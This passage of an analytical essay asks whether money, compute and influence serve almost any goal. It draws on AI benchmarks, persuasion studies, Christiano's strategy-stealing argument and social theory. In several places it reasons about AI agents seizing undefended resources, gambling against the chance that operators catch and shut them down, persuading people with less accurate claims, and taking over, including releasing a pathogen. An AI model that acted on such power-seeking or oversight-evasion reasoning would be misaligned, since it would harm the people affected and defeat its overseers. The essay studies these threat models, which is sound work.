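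Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on the scale. For mathematical convenience, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index. On that definition, the same data follow a power law with an exponent of 6.5, so ten times the compute multiplies capability by about three million. Neither scale is the true one. A point on the index has no fixed value, so we can't tell how much an agent gains from more compute without knowing its goal. The theorem prover's gains, for example, are naturally measured in theorems.

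*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of higher-performing models fell almost 32-fold a year, while the price of the weakest fell only about 1.7-fold. If its task can wait, an agent with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by waiting a year than by working to double its money. Waiting would not help an agent that needs the best performance available today. The study also found that on some benchmarks, a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models.

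A recent test came closer to the theorem prover's problem. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected 68 difficult conjectures that were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A solution counted only if it was a formal proof or disproof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. A run of 68 attempts cost roughly $20,000, so each of Astra's solutions cost about $10,000.

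Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. Spending eleven times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions, and the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each.

Most of that money went on failures. Astra's 14 successful proofs and disproofs, including repeats, cost only about $4,600 in total. It solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, but 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing. The whole project would have been cheap if the researchers had known in advance which conjectures Astra could solve. They didn't, which is the situation Cotton-Barratt had in mind.

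An accounting problem provided a small test of a bigger budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers estimated its costs using the prices of an older model, which turned out to be about half as expensive. Attempts meant to stop at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. With nearly twice the intended budget, Astra solved three conjectures instead of two. The third cost $405, and the researchers left it out of the official score.

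By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra's September results are therefore weak evidence of how many of these conjectures a different system could solve.

Software developers can do much more work without achieving proportionally more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. The developers published more new apps, but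 total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which would limit the gain from unlimited AI effort to 26% in the equal-weights example above. The weights may not be equal in real software, but the estimate suggests that buying more coding agents without hiring people to review and test their code soon becomes a waste of money.

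### What an agent would risk for more

None of these curves turns downward, so diminishing returns don't imply that an agent will at some point have enough. On the capped curve, going from 1,000 units of resources to 10,000 adds less than 0.002 units of progress, but an agent that cares only about progress will still take the extra 9,000 if it gives up nothing to get them. Diminishing returns limit how much the agent will give up for more resources. If nobody defends those resources, it may take them even though they add almost nothing to its progress and matter a great deal to their owners.

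Its attitude to risk does change. Suppose an agent can stake everything it has on a chance to multiply it by ten, and losing would leave it with no resources and no progress. The table shows the probability of winning above which the gamble raises the agent's expected progress. The first column is for an agent whose progress is proportional to its resources.

| Resources now | Proportional | Power law | Logarithmic | Capped |
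|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 67% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 46% | 75% | 99% |

The agent with proportional returns will accept a 90% chance of ruin however rich it becomes. The agent with capped returns becomes very cautious as it gets richer. Once it has 100 units, a 1% chance that its operators will catch it and shut it down is enough to deter it. Some supervision is needed to deter an agent like this, but it doesn't have to be very reliable.

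The curves flatten later when a resource is fungible. If an agent can divide 100 units among ten projects, each with its own capped curve, it makes about 18 units of progress, compared with 1.98 if it can spend them on only one. An agent can split money this way, but mostly can't do the same with a gift card. An agent with a broad goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, will therefore still have uses for money long after an agent that wants to prove one particular theorem has none left.

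### Bounded goals and the pursuit of certainty

An agent that is already 99% sure of achieving its goal can raise its chances by at most one percentage point, however many resources it gains. If a plan to acquire the world's chips had a 2% chance of ruining the goal, the agent would do better not to try it. For the same reason, a million dollars is of little use to the person in Sharadin's example who wants a stick of gum.

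An agent that maximizes its chance of success always has a reason to keep going, because that chance is never exactly 100%. Even the last percentage point is worth having, which is why Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips would keep checking its count.

However, the benefit of each further check shrinks quickly. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt and each check halves it. After ten checks, the doubt is about 0.001%, and an eleventh would lower it by about one in 200,000. The agent will run that check only if the chance of spoiling the result, for example by damaging a paperclip or alarming its operator, is smaller still. Bostrom's argument therefore suits a singleton much better than an agent that its operator can switch off.

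Money can't remove every doubt, either. If the agent's counting program has a bug, running it on a thousand computers will give the same wrong answer on all of them. Further checks help only if they are independent of the earlier ones and the agent can still correct any mistake it finds. For example, if an agent had to deliver 32 paperclips by noon, recounting them at one o'clock can't improve its chances of success.

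Designers could also tell the agent to stop once it is 99% sure that it has met its goal. It would then have no reason to try for the last percentage point, but the instruction does not specify how to reach 99%. The agent could satisfy it by buying a box of paperclips or by buying the factory that makes them. It has a reason to prefer the box only if it has some other use for the money or if its goal takes into account the side effects of buying a factory.

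## Influence: what it is, what buys it and what it can be spent on

An agent that wanted to buy a paperclip factory would need more than the asking price. The owners would have to agree to sell, a competition authority might have to approve the sale, and the workers would have to stay. All of this depends on other people's decisions, which the agent can change only if it has influence.

Most influence works only on certain people and certain subjects, though some is a little like money in that its holder can use it for many purposes. Turning money into influence is slow and uncertain.

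### Four kinds of influence

Suppose the theorem prover wants free time on a university's supercomputer. If it ran the computing centre, it could order the staff to reserve the time, which would be *formal authority*. If it maintained the centre's software and nobody else could, it could threaten to stop, which would be *bargaining power*. If the staff had relied on its advice for years, they might take its word that the project was worthwhile, which would be *trust*. Or it could write an application good enough to convince a committee that had never heard of it, which would be *persuasion*.

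| Kind | Can the holder transfer it? | Does it keep? | Does it serve unrelated ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Rarely, because it belongs to the office | Until the holder leaves the post | Only within the limits of the office |
| Bargaining power | Yes, by selling whatever others need | Until they find another supplier | Often, if the other side will trade concessions |
| Trust | Only by vouching for someone | For years, though one betrayal can end it | Mostly within the subject that earned it |
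| Persuasion | A person can teach it, and software can copy it | Yes, though audiences grow wary | On many subjects, with some audiences |

A judge can send a stranger to prison but can't order that stranger to lend her a car. Similarly, an AI agent with administrator rights on a company's servers can delete any account, but nobody has to listen to its views on the company's budget.

Bargaining power is the most widely useful kind of influence, because someone who controls a thing that others need can ask for almost anything in return. If the guesses about OpenAI's change of mind over Cursor are right, SpaceX got access to language models partly because it had data centres to rent. Trust is harder to transfer. A respected mathematician can introduce the theorem prover to her colleagues, but she will lose some of her own reputation if its proofs turn out to be wrong.

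### Is influence a kind of money?

The Harvard sociologist Talcott Parsons thought the similarity between influence and money was deep. His essay on the subject, published in English in 1963 and translated into Spanish as *Sobre el Concepto de Influencia*, begins with the ways one person can get another to do something. An offer improves the other person's situation and a threat worsens it. Persuasion gives them reasons to think the action is good for them without changing their situation, and an appeal to duty makes them feel guilty if they refuse.

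Parsons matched each of these with a general-purpose medium. Money works through offers. Political power secures obligations, backed by the threat of punishment. Influence works through persuasion, and "generalized commitments", such as a sense of professional honour, work through duty. His "influence" is therefore narrower than the everyday word. It covers trust and persuasion, while bargaining and formal authority fall mostly under money and power. *The Concept of Influence*, an English abstract of the essay, describes influence as a "generalized medium of persuasion".

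Parsons thought an influential person's word was like a banknote, because people accept it without checking what backs it. In one of his examples, a man who refuses to make a will changes his mind when a doctor tells him he has incurable cancer. The diagnosis gives him the reason, but he probably can't read the scans, so he also has to rely on the doctor's standing.

Parsons thought that influence depended on solidarity much as money once depended on gold. People trust members of their own family or community because they don't expect someone who shares their interests to deceive them. Few people could influence anyone outside their own circle on that basis alone, just as an economy could hardly run on gold coins. With a reputation, people can also influence strangers, provided that people mostly deserve their reputations.

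He also thought that influence gets used up. A leader who asks followers for support on every small matter has less left for a large one. The boy who cried wolf used up his influence on jokes and had none left when the wolf came.

Parsons's most original suggestion was that influence can grow in much the way money does through banking. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money while the depositors still treat it as theirs, so more money circulates. People who join a voluntary association similarly lend it their names. Its leaders then speak for all of them on questions most members have never considered, which lets them commit more influence than anyone explicitly gave them. The leaders could not do this if every member insisted on approving every statement, just as a bank could not keep lending if all its depositors wanted their money on the same day.

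On this view, influence can suffer from inflation, when experts claim to know more than they do, and from deflation. Parsons saw McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in American public life in the 1950s, as a deflation. Its demand for absolute loyalty was like refusing any payment except gold.

In *Money and Power* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin accepted that politics involves exchange but argued that Parsons had compared the wrong things. Money is something a person possesses, whereas power is a relation between people. He thought power should instead be compared with *purchasing power*, which also needs someone on the other side. Robinson Crusoe had neither power nor purchasing power until Friday arrived. Money is only one way to get purchasing power, and it doesn't always work. For example, an American who puts a quarter into a French vending machine gets nothing.

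Baldwin wrote that politics lacks an agreed unit of value. If an economy had 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other. Politicians are in roughly this position. Nobody can say how many votes on a farm bill are worth one ambassadorship, so they have to barter. Baldwin thought the closest things to political money were the signs of legitimate office, such as titles, badges and votes. Even an impostor in a police uniform can give orders for a while. But people can't save up badges and spend them on other goals, such as a mathematical proof.

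The French sociologist François Chazel objected to the analogy for a different reason. In *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* (1964), he argues that power is a concrete capacity that rests on force and exists before any law recognizes it. Power also creates a hierarchy, because someone who obeys an order remains a subordinate afterwards, whereas someone who sells bread for cash owes the buyer nothing more.

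Baldwin's point matters most for a claim about almost any goal. Parsons was probably right that people can spend influence, lend it and lose it. But an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need can save dollars, because any seller will take them. It can save influence only with particular groups, such as mathematicians or regulators, who may turn out not to matter to its goal.

### The cost of converting money into influence

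The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in 1986 that money, education and social connections are forms of capital, and that people can convert one into another with effort. Money can buy some goods directly, but others are available only through relationships. People can rely on these relationships in times of need only if they have kept them up for years, apparently for their own sake.

Bourdieu measured the effort of turning money into friendship by the time it takes. The giver has to choose a gift, think about what the recipient would like, and deliver it in person. This effort is what turns a payment into something that earns gratitude, though an accountant would see it as waste because cash is quicker. The giver also risks getting nothing back, because a gift comes with no contract and the recipient may be ungrateful. Bourdieu thought this risk grew the better people disguised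 the economic side of the exchange.

How much influence money buys therefore depends on when the holder starts spending it. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a year for ten years on dinners, conferences and help for the officials of a small town. When it needs a permit, the officials will at least return its calls. A company that spends the same $100,000 in the week of the hearing may gain no influence and be investigated for bribery.

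A personal letter is valuable partly because it took someone's time. A software agent could write a thousand friendly letters in a minute, with almost none of the effort Bourdieu describes. But if recipients know that the sender wrote a thousand, they learn much less from each letter about how the sender will treat them.

Since goodwill is hard to store, it is often better to store money. A politician can save unspent money for an election two years later, when advertising bought now would no longer be available to show voters. *WAR CHESTS AS PRECAUTIONARY SAVINGS* models how members of the US House of Representatives build up campaign funds. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether members do this to scare off challengers. Goodliffe deliberately left that motive out and predicted that members would save when they faced weak opponents and could keep the money for a harder race. Elections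 between 1982 and 1998 fitted the model well.

### How many votes does money buy?

Elections provide some of the best evidence on buying influence because researchers can count both the dollars and the votes. Even so, it is hard to tell how much the spending affected the result. Winning candidates often spend more than losers, but donors prefer to back likely winners, and good candidates attract both money and votes.

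The economist Steven Levitt estimated the effect of campaign spending by looking at elections in which the same two people faced each other more than once. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) compares the change in each candidate's spending with the change in the vote. Anything that stayed the same between the two contests, such as a candidate's charm or a district's politics, could not explain the change in the vote. Earlier studies had typically found that challengers' spending had a large effect. Levitt's estimates were about a tenth as large, and the effect was extremely small whoever spent the money. In *Freakonomics* (2005), he and the journalist Stephen Dubner wrote that a winning candidate who halves their spending loses about one percentage point of the vote, and a losing candidate who doubles theirs gains about one.

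Levitt's method can't account for things that change between two contests. A challenger may be better known the second time, or a scandal may put the seat in danger and lead the incumbent to spend more, which would make spending look less useful than it is. The political scientist Alan Gerber addressed this problem in Senate elections with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that change how much candidates spend but should not affect the vote in any other way, such as the challenger's wealth. Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes Using Instrumental Variables*, found that the incumbent's advantage in spending adds 6% to the incumbent's vote share in an average race, enough to decide many elections. But rich challengers may differ from poor ones in other ways that voters notice, which would make this estimate less reliable.

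Money may also affect who stands for election. In 1976, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Buckley v. Valeo* removed limits on campaign spending in 26 states. Afterwards, more Republicans and fewer Democrats ran for state offices there, and the Republican share of the vote rose. Comparing two candidates already on the ballot would miss an effect like this.

Field experiments avoid the problem of hidden causes by choosing at random which voters a campaign contacts. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 such experiments from US general elections, mostly on mail, phone calls and visits from canvassers. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. They ran nine more experiments, and the average effect was again zero.

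There were two exceptions. Campaigns changed minds when they contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded before people voted. Persuasion also worked in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party and many have no firm opinion. So money seems to buy influence most easily on questions that people haven't yet thought much about. An agent that wanted to change an obscure zoning rule could do well with a budget that would have no noticeable effect in a presidential election.

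In the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, used his own money to gain attention very quickly but came nowhere near winning the nomination. He spent more than $1 billion in about four months, and his national support rose from a few per cent to the mid-teens, which few late entrants manage. But on the day he first appeared on ballots he won only American Samoa, and he withdrew the next day. He received roughly 2.5 million votes, or about one for every $400 he spent. This is one case with no comparison group, and he would surely have received fewer votes without the advertising.

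### From compute to persuasion

AI systems may be able to turn compute into influence without advertising or dinners. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This doesn't contradict Kalla and Broockman, who measured the effects of campaigns. A campaign has to reach people who throw away leaflets and don't answer the door, while people in a persuasion experiment have agreed to take part. Kalla and Broockman also found that effects measured straight after contact usually don't last until election day. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a changed answer on a questionnaire, because the donor gives something up, but it too happens soon after the conversation. The finding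 is therefore good evidence that AI can persuade people who are listening, but it doesn't show how many people will listen or how long they will stay persuaded.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Models built with ten times as much compute moved opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more, so persuasiveness, like performance on many other tasks, seems to grow roughly with the logarithm of compute. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its answers with information, helped more than size did but also made the models' claims less accurate.

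That loss of accuracy matters because of what Parsons said about inflation. A system that persuades with unreliable claims will do well until people find out. If they then stop believing AI systems in general, an honest agent will find it harder to convince anyone, even though it has spent none of its influence.

A persuasive AI agent has an advantage over a politician who gives good speeches, because it can hold a million conversations at once. But its rivals may be able to do the same.

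### Influence as a share of the total

Compute does the same calculations for its owner however much other people have. Influence is often relative, as positional goods are, because several parties want to move the same decision in different directions. Economists represent such a contest with a simple formula, in which a party's chance of getting its way is

own spending ÷ total spending.

Against a rival who spends 10, spending 10 gives a 50% chance of winning, spending 20 gives 67%, and spending 40 gives 80%. The first extra 10 adds 17 percentage points, while the next 20 adds only 13. If both sides double their spending, their chances stay the same and both have less money.

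Under the formula, a small spender can also easily dilute a large one's share. In 2025, investors and executives including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation of AI. It planned to spend more than $100 million, much of it on the 2026 midterm elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. If nobody else spent anything, $100 million against $20 million would be 83% of the total. Another $20 million on the smaller side would cut the larger side's share to 71%, and Leading the Future would have to spend another $100 million to get back to 83%.

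A share of the spending is not a share of the votes, however, and the simple formula greatly exaggerates what money does in elections. If two candidates start level and one halves their spending, the formula predicts a fall from 50% to 33%. Levitt and Dubner's figure is a fall of one point. To fit that figure, one can raise each side's spending to a power *r* before dividing:

own spending^*r* ÷ (own spending^*r* + rival's spending^*r*).

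The simple formula sets *r* to 1. For the loss to be one point, *r* must be about 0.06, and a candidate who outspends a rival ten to one then gets about 53% of the vote. This extends Levitt and Dubner's rule of thumb well beyond the spending differences it came from, but it fits Bloomberg's experience better than the simple formula does.

How much rivals waste on a contest also depends on *r*. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to each of two parties. With *r* = 1, a party that spends *x* against *y* can expect a net gain of 100*x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*. An extra unit of spending brings in 100*y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)², so the party should keep spending until this falls to 1. If both do this, each spends 25, and together they waste half the value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 25, compared with 50 if they had agreed to toss a coin.

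With *r* = 0.06, each party spends only 1.5. When money has little effect on a decision, even a party that cares a lot about the result has little reason to spend more. An agent's demand for influence therefore depends on both how much it wants to win and how well its spending works.

### Can people copy an AI's route to influence?

If influence helps with almost any goal, people can gather it as well as machines can. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano based a hopeful argument on this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He began with a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people don't share, controls 1% of all resources and people control 99%. He asked whether people could expect to decide how 99% of the universe's resources are eventually used.

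An argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor suggests that people who start with 99% of resources could keep their share of influence when competing with an AI that has the other 1%. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, then each group can copy whatever plan the AI adopts to gain influence. There are then 100 players in identical positions competing for a fixed total, so each should expect 1% of it, and the human groups together should expect 99%. This is called a strategy-stealing argument, after a proof technique in game theory, because the groups copy the AI's plan.

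The fixed total is essential to Taylor's argument, which is about *unit-sum* games. In these games the players' payoffs always add up to 1, so whatever one player gains, the rest must lose. Her theorems also cover rather special cases, and one of them assumes that a coalition knows the other players' strategies in advance.

Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning influence whose holders can decide later what to use it for. He needs this condition because people don't yet know what they want in the distant future, so they can compete with a machine that does know only if they can gain influence first and choose how to use it afterwards. The assumption is thus a version of the claim that influence is a generic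 means, and it fails wherever influence serves some goals better than others.

Christiano himself listed eleven ways it could fail. Several concern what it takes to use influence. It is easier to train an AI system towards a goal that is easy to check, such as raising a company's profits, than towards a good life for the company's customers. If someone tells each kind of system to gather influence, the profit-seeking one may therefore do it better. Institutions have the same problem, because it is easier to hold a manager to a sales target than to a vague ideal. Large groups also cooperate more easily around a simple aim.

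Persuasion can also favour some values over others. If one side's ideas are easier to argue for, it will gain supporters without spending anything, and its opponents can't copy the strategy without giving up what they believe. People are more easily persuaded than they would like to be. Someone who talks every day to a very persuasive machine might keep all their money and votes but come to use them for the machine's goals instead of the ones they started with.

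People are physically fragile too. A machine could release a pathogen that kills people and leaves computers running, and people have no equally easy way to retaliate. They might survive in sealed shelters, but they would have to pay for them and live in them. An AI system that wants only influence would have neither burden.

Two more failures arise because some parties have less to lose. A group that doesn't mind destroying the world can demand concessions by threatening to do so, a threat that wouldn't be believable from a group that cares about the world. Similarly, if an experiment might give whoever runs it a great advantage but has a small chance of killing everybody, those who care least about the risk will run it first.

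The writer Wei Dai thinks that such cases undermine the whole approach, because the real world, and technological races in particular, is obviously not zero-sum. Dai illustrates this with a game between A and B in which at most one player can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at 0.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B can press the same button with a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B will press if it gets the chance, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

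B wins without doing anything dangerous. Both players could press the same button with the same odds, but A has more to lose from a disaster because it cares about what happens if B wins. A would press if it cared as little about B's victory as B does about A's, so it could copy B's strategy only by changing its values.

Dai's other example is about colonizing space. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning what they own, with the simple contest formula setting their shares of it. As in the contest for a prize of 100, each burns a quarter of the prize's value, which here is half of what it owns. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had split the second galaxy peacefully. This kind of fight shrinks the total, which can't happen in a unit-sum game.

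Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees about how much this matters. He argues that if people had fully solved alignment, the situation would be nearly unit-sum for those who care mostly about the very long run, because they want a share of long-run resources and the total is roughly fixed. He also doubts that a race into space would use up much of those resources, since a tiny part of a galaxy's energy is enough to send out huge numbers of probes at nearly the speed of light. Dai replies that competitors could still gain by sending more ships, and that even the possibility of a destructive war gives a bargaining advantage to the side more willing to fight. Much of this depends on engineering that nobody can test. Greenblatt's assumption that alignment is solved is also a large one, because alignment was the first problem on Christiano's list.

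Christiano agrees that the assumption is false, but he thinks it is a good enough approximation to reason with, and that each failure on the list is a problem for people to work on. Most of the eleven failures would remain even in a unit-sum world, so Dai's objection doesn't cover them. Christiano's approach at least identifies what would have to change for a human group to keep its share.

They also disagreed about whether flexible influence would get people what they want. In the discussion after the post, Dai argued that people make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. He said an AI system that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands its user's real goals and plans for them, especially if unaligned systems are around to exploit the errors. Christiano replied that he had in mind something closer to a request for influence that the person can use later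 than a narrow instruction, such as an order to start a car company. But he shared some of the worry, and mentioned people who might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Christiano also suggested treating people as competitors only to the extent that they care about the long-term future. Those who care less would start with a smaller share, which he called a one-time advantage for AI systems that care more. This resembles Becker's result about patient households, except that in Becker's model those households end up with everything.

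## Goods that cannot be bought and goods that depend on rank

Christiano wanted people to gather influence now and decide later what to use it for. The imagined people in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) are in a similar position. They choose the basic rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. They don't know whether they will be rich, clever or healthy, or what they will want from life, which might be to become a nun or a racing driver.

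In Rawls's theory, people who choose a society's rules without knowing their own goals can still compare sets of rules by the primary goods each would give them, since these should be useful whatever their goals are. The primary goods that society distributes are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the conditions for self-respect. Some people may turn out not to want much money, perhaps for religious reasons, but Rawls thought they should still choose as if they wanted more, because nobody would force them to accept it.

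Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods are much more useful for some ways of life than for others. They suit people with private plans, who mainly need resources and freedom from interference. They do less for someone who thinks people can live well only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members work together to develop their higher abilities. In the same year, Adina Schwartz described a socialist who wants meaningful work and only modest wealth. She can turn down extra money, but Rawls's rules might produce a society in which most people want to get richer, and she would have to live in it.

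Her case weakens the argument that an unwanted resource is harmless because its holder can ignore it. She can ignore her own money, but other people's money still affects her.

Amartya Sen argued in *Equality of What?*, a lecture published in 1980, that Rawls paid too much attention to goods and too little to what people can do with them. Suppose two people each have $20,000 a year, and one has to spend $8,000 on a wheelchair and special transport to get about as easily as the other. They want the same thing and have the same money, but they convert it into mobility at different rates. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities instead, such as whether they can move around, feed themselves and take part in the life of their community.

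Rawls replied to his critics mainly by claiming less for primary goods. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he described them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life. He also argued that no society has room for every way of life, so a just society may leave some harder to follow. In reply to Sen, he assumed that all citizens have the basic abilities they need to take part in society, and left illness and injury to be dealt with by later laws on medical care.

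This may be a good reply about justice, because what citizens owe one another need not be equally useful for every purpose, but it is much less helpful for predicting what an agent will do. An AI system may not be a citizen in Rawls's sense, and even a fair measure of citizens' shares might be a poor guide to what advances the system's goal.

Rawls's critics mostly accepted that money buys things, but disagreed about how much good those things do. Some goals require things that money can't buy, for several unrelated reasons.

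### Sales that laws and customs forbid

The political philosopher Michael Walzer listed *blocked exchanges*, trades that a society forbids, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Americans may not buy or sell people, votes, court verdicts, political offices or exemptions from jury service, for example. Walzer defended such bans because he thought success in one area of life, such as business, shouldn't give anyone control over all the others. He was in effect arguing that societies should stop money from becoming useful for almost any goal.

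People can change their minds about what money should be allowed to buy. In 1863, during the American Civil War, a Union draftee could pay $300 to avoid service. The fee caused great resentment, and Congress ended this option for most men the next year.

The economist Alvin Roth, in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), studied sales that some people want to make and others want to prevent. Lending at interest was once such a sale in much of Europe, and selling kidneys is one almost everywhere today. Roth also helped design a way around the kidney ban. If two patients each have a willing donor whose kidney doesn't match, the donors can swap so that each patient gets a kidney that does. US law allows the swap but not the sale, so a patient can legally get a kidney in exchange for a friend's kidney but not for money.

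The million dollars would still help a little. American patients may join waiting lists in several regions if they can reach each hospital quickly, which is easier with a private plane. When buying something is banned, money often still improves a person's chances of getting it.

A very capable agent could get around a ban on sales by breaking the law or by finding a way to do without a seller. For example, if it learned to grow a kidney from a patient's own cells, it would not need to buy one. Bans on sales therefore limit the usefulness of money more than that of energy, matter and knowledge. They could still seriously hinder a software agent that has a bank account but no laboratory.

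The agent could not produce a political office in a laboratory, though, because people hold office only if others recognize that they do. Since buying offices is banned, the agent would need to win over voters or officials, which takes influence.

### Goods that payment spoils

Walzer's list also includes love, friendship and honours, but a law against selling these is hardly necessary. A lonely man who pays someone to have dinner with him every week gets company and perhaps good conversation, but if he wanted someone who would come without the money, he still doesn't have that. A writer who bribes a prize committee gets the trophy but not the committee's good opinion of the book, which was the reason for wanting the trophy.

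Bourdieu saw that gifts work in a similar way. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) point out in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* that even economists, who know that cash lets the recipient choose, seldom give it to friends and family at holidays.

Some goods also can't be bought, because trying to get them prevents people from having them. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls these *states that are essentially by-products*, which people can reach only while aiming at something else. For example, someone who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and someone who tries to be spontaneous fails.

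Resources can still help indirectly. An insomniac can buy a sleeping pill, which works without any effort of will. Such states are also easier to produce in other people than in oneself. A good host can plan a party at which the guests behave spontaneously, provided they don't notice the planning. A capable agent that wanted people to be relaxed, impressed or in love might therefore succeed, though its methods could amount to manipulation. Elster's point applies more strongly to the agent's own states, if it has any of this kind.

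### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that payment can change what it buys comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. The parents' contract didn't mention a penalty for lateness. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for 20 weeks in 1998.

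For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. In the fifth week, six of the centres, picked at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, added to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing. In the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explaining why.

The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the figures for the individual centres.

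| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine at six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that introduced a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. If parents had treated lateness like any other purchase, they would have been late less often when its price rose from zero to 10 shekels, and they would have returned to their old habits once it was free again.

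Gneezy and Rustichini offered several explanations and said they couldn't tell which was right. Parents may have first seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and then, once it had a price, as a service they could buy whenever it was convenient. If so, removing the fine would not make them see it as a kindness again, because they would see the same service at a price of zero.

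But the fine may not have spoiled anything. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine may have taught them that the owner was lenient and that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, which they still knew after it was removed. Lateness may also have led to more lateness, because a parent who expects the teacher to be waiting for other children anyway does little extra harm by being late.

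These explanations have different consequences for what money can do. If the fine ended a kindness, payment destroyed something valuable that parents had been getting for free. If parents merely learned that the owner was lenient, her threat was too small, and a much larger fine would have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would probably have kept parents punctual under either explanation.

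They also reported an experiment in which they paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. A group offered an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than a group offered no bonus.

### Does money usually drive out goodwill?

Economists call this effect *crowding out*, meaning that a payment weakens the reasons people already had for doing something. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found it often in the 50 experiments they surveyed, though payments sometimes strengthened people's other motives. They suggest that crowding out can happen because people learn from a payment what the payer thinks of them, take it as a sign that ordinary moral rules don't apply, or feel controlled by it.

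They also repeat a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked for the US president's office in the early 1950s. Friday meetings often ran late, and the staff willingly came back on Saturday morning. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, the Saturday meetings almost disappeared. The story is a good illustration but weak evidence, since overtime pay also gave whoever called the meetings a reason to stop calling them.

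Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) ran a laboratory experiment, *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, in which they paid people to accept a contract to do some work. Anyone who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with more to do. Some participants could break it without paying, some had to pay the partner a small fine, and some had to pay a fine in proportion to the extra work. All three groups did the same amount of work on average.

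The average combined two opposite effects, since fines made selfish participants work more and generous ones work less. But when the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, generous participants became more likely to do the work. This fits the idea that paying the partner had felt like a fair exchange for breaking the contract. The results also suggest that the effect of a fine in Haifa depended on what kind of parents used the centres.

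Paying people to do good seems to work better than these results might suggest. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 decisions. Payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people on average conserved no less than if they had never been paid. The decisions came from experimental games, so they may not show how people treat their own land.

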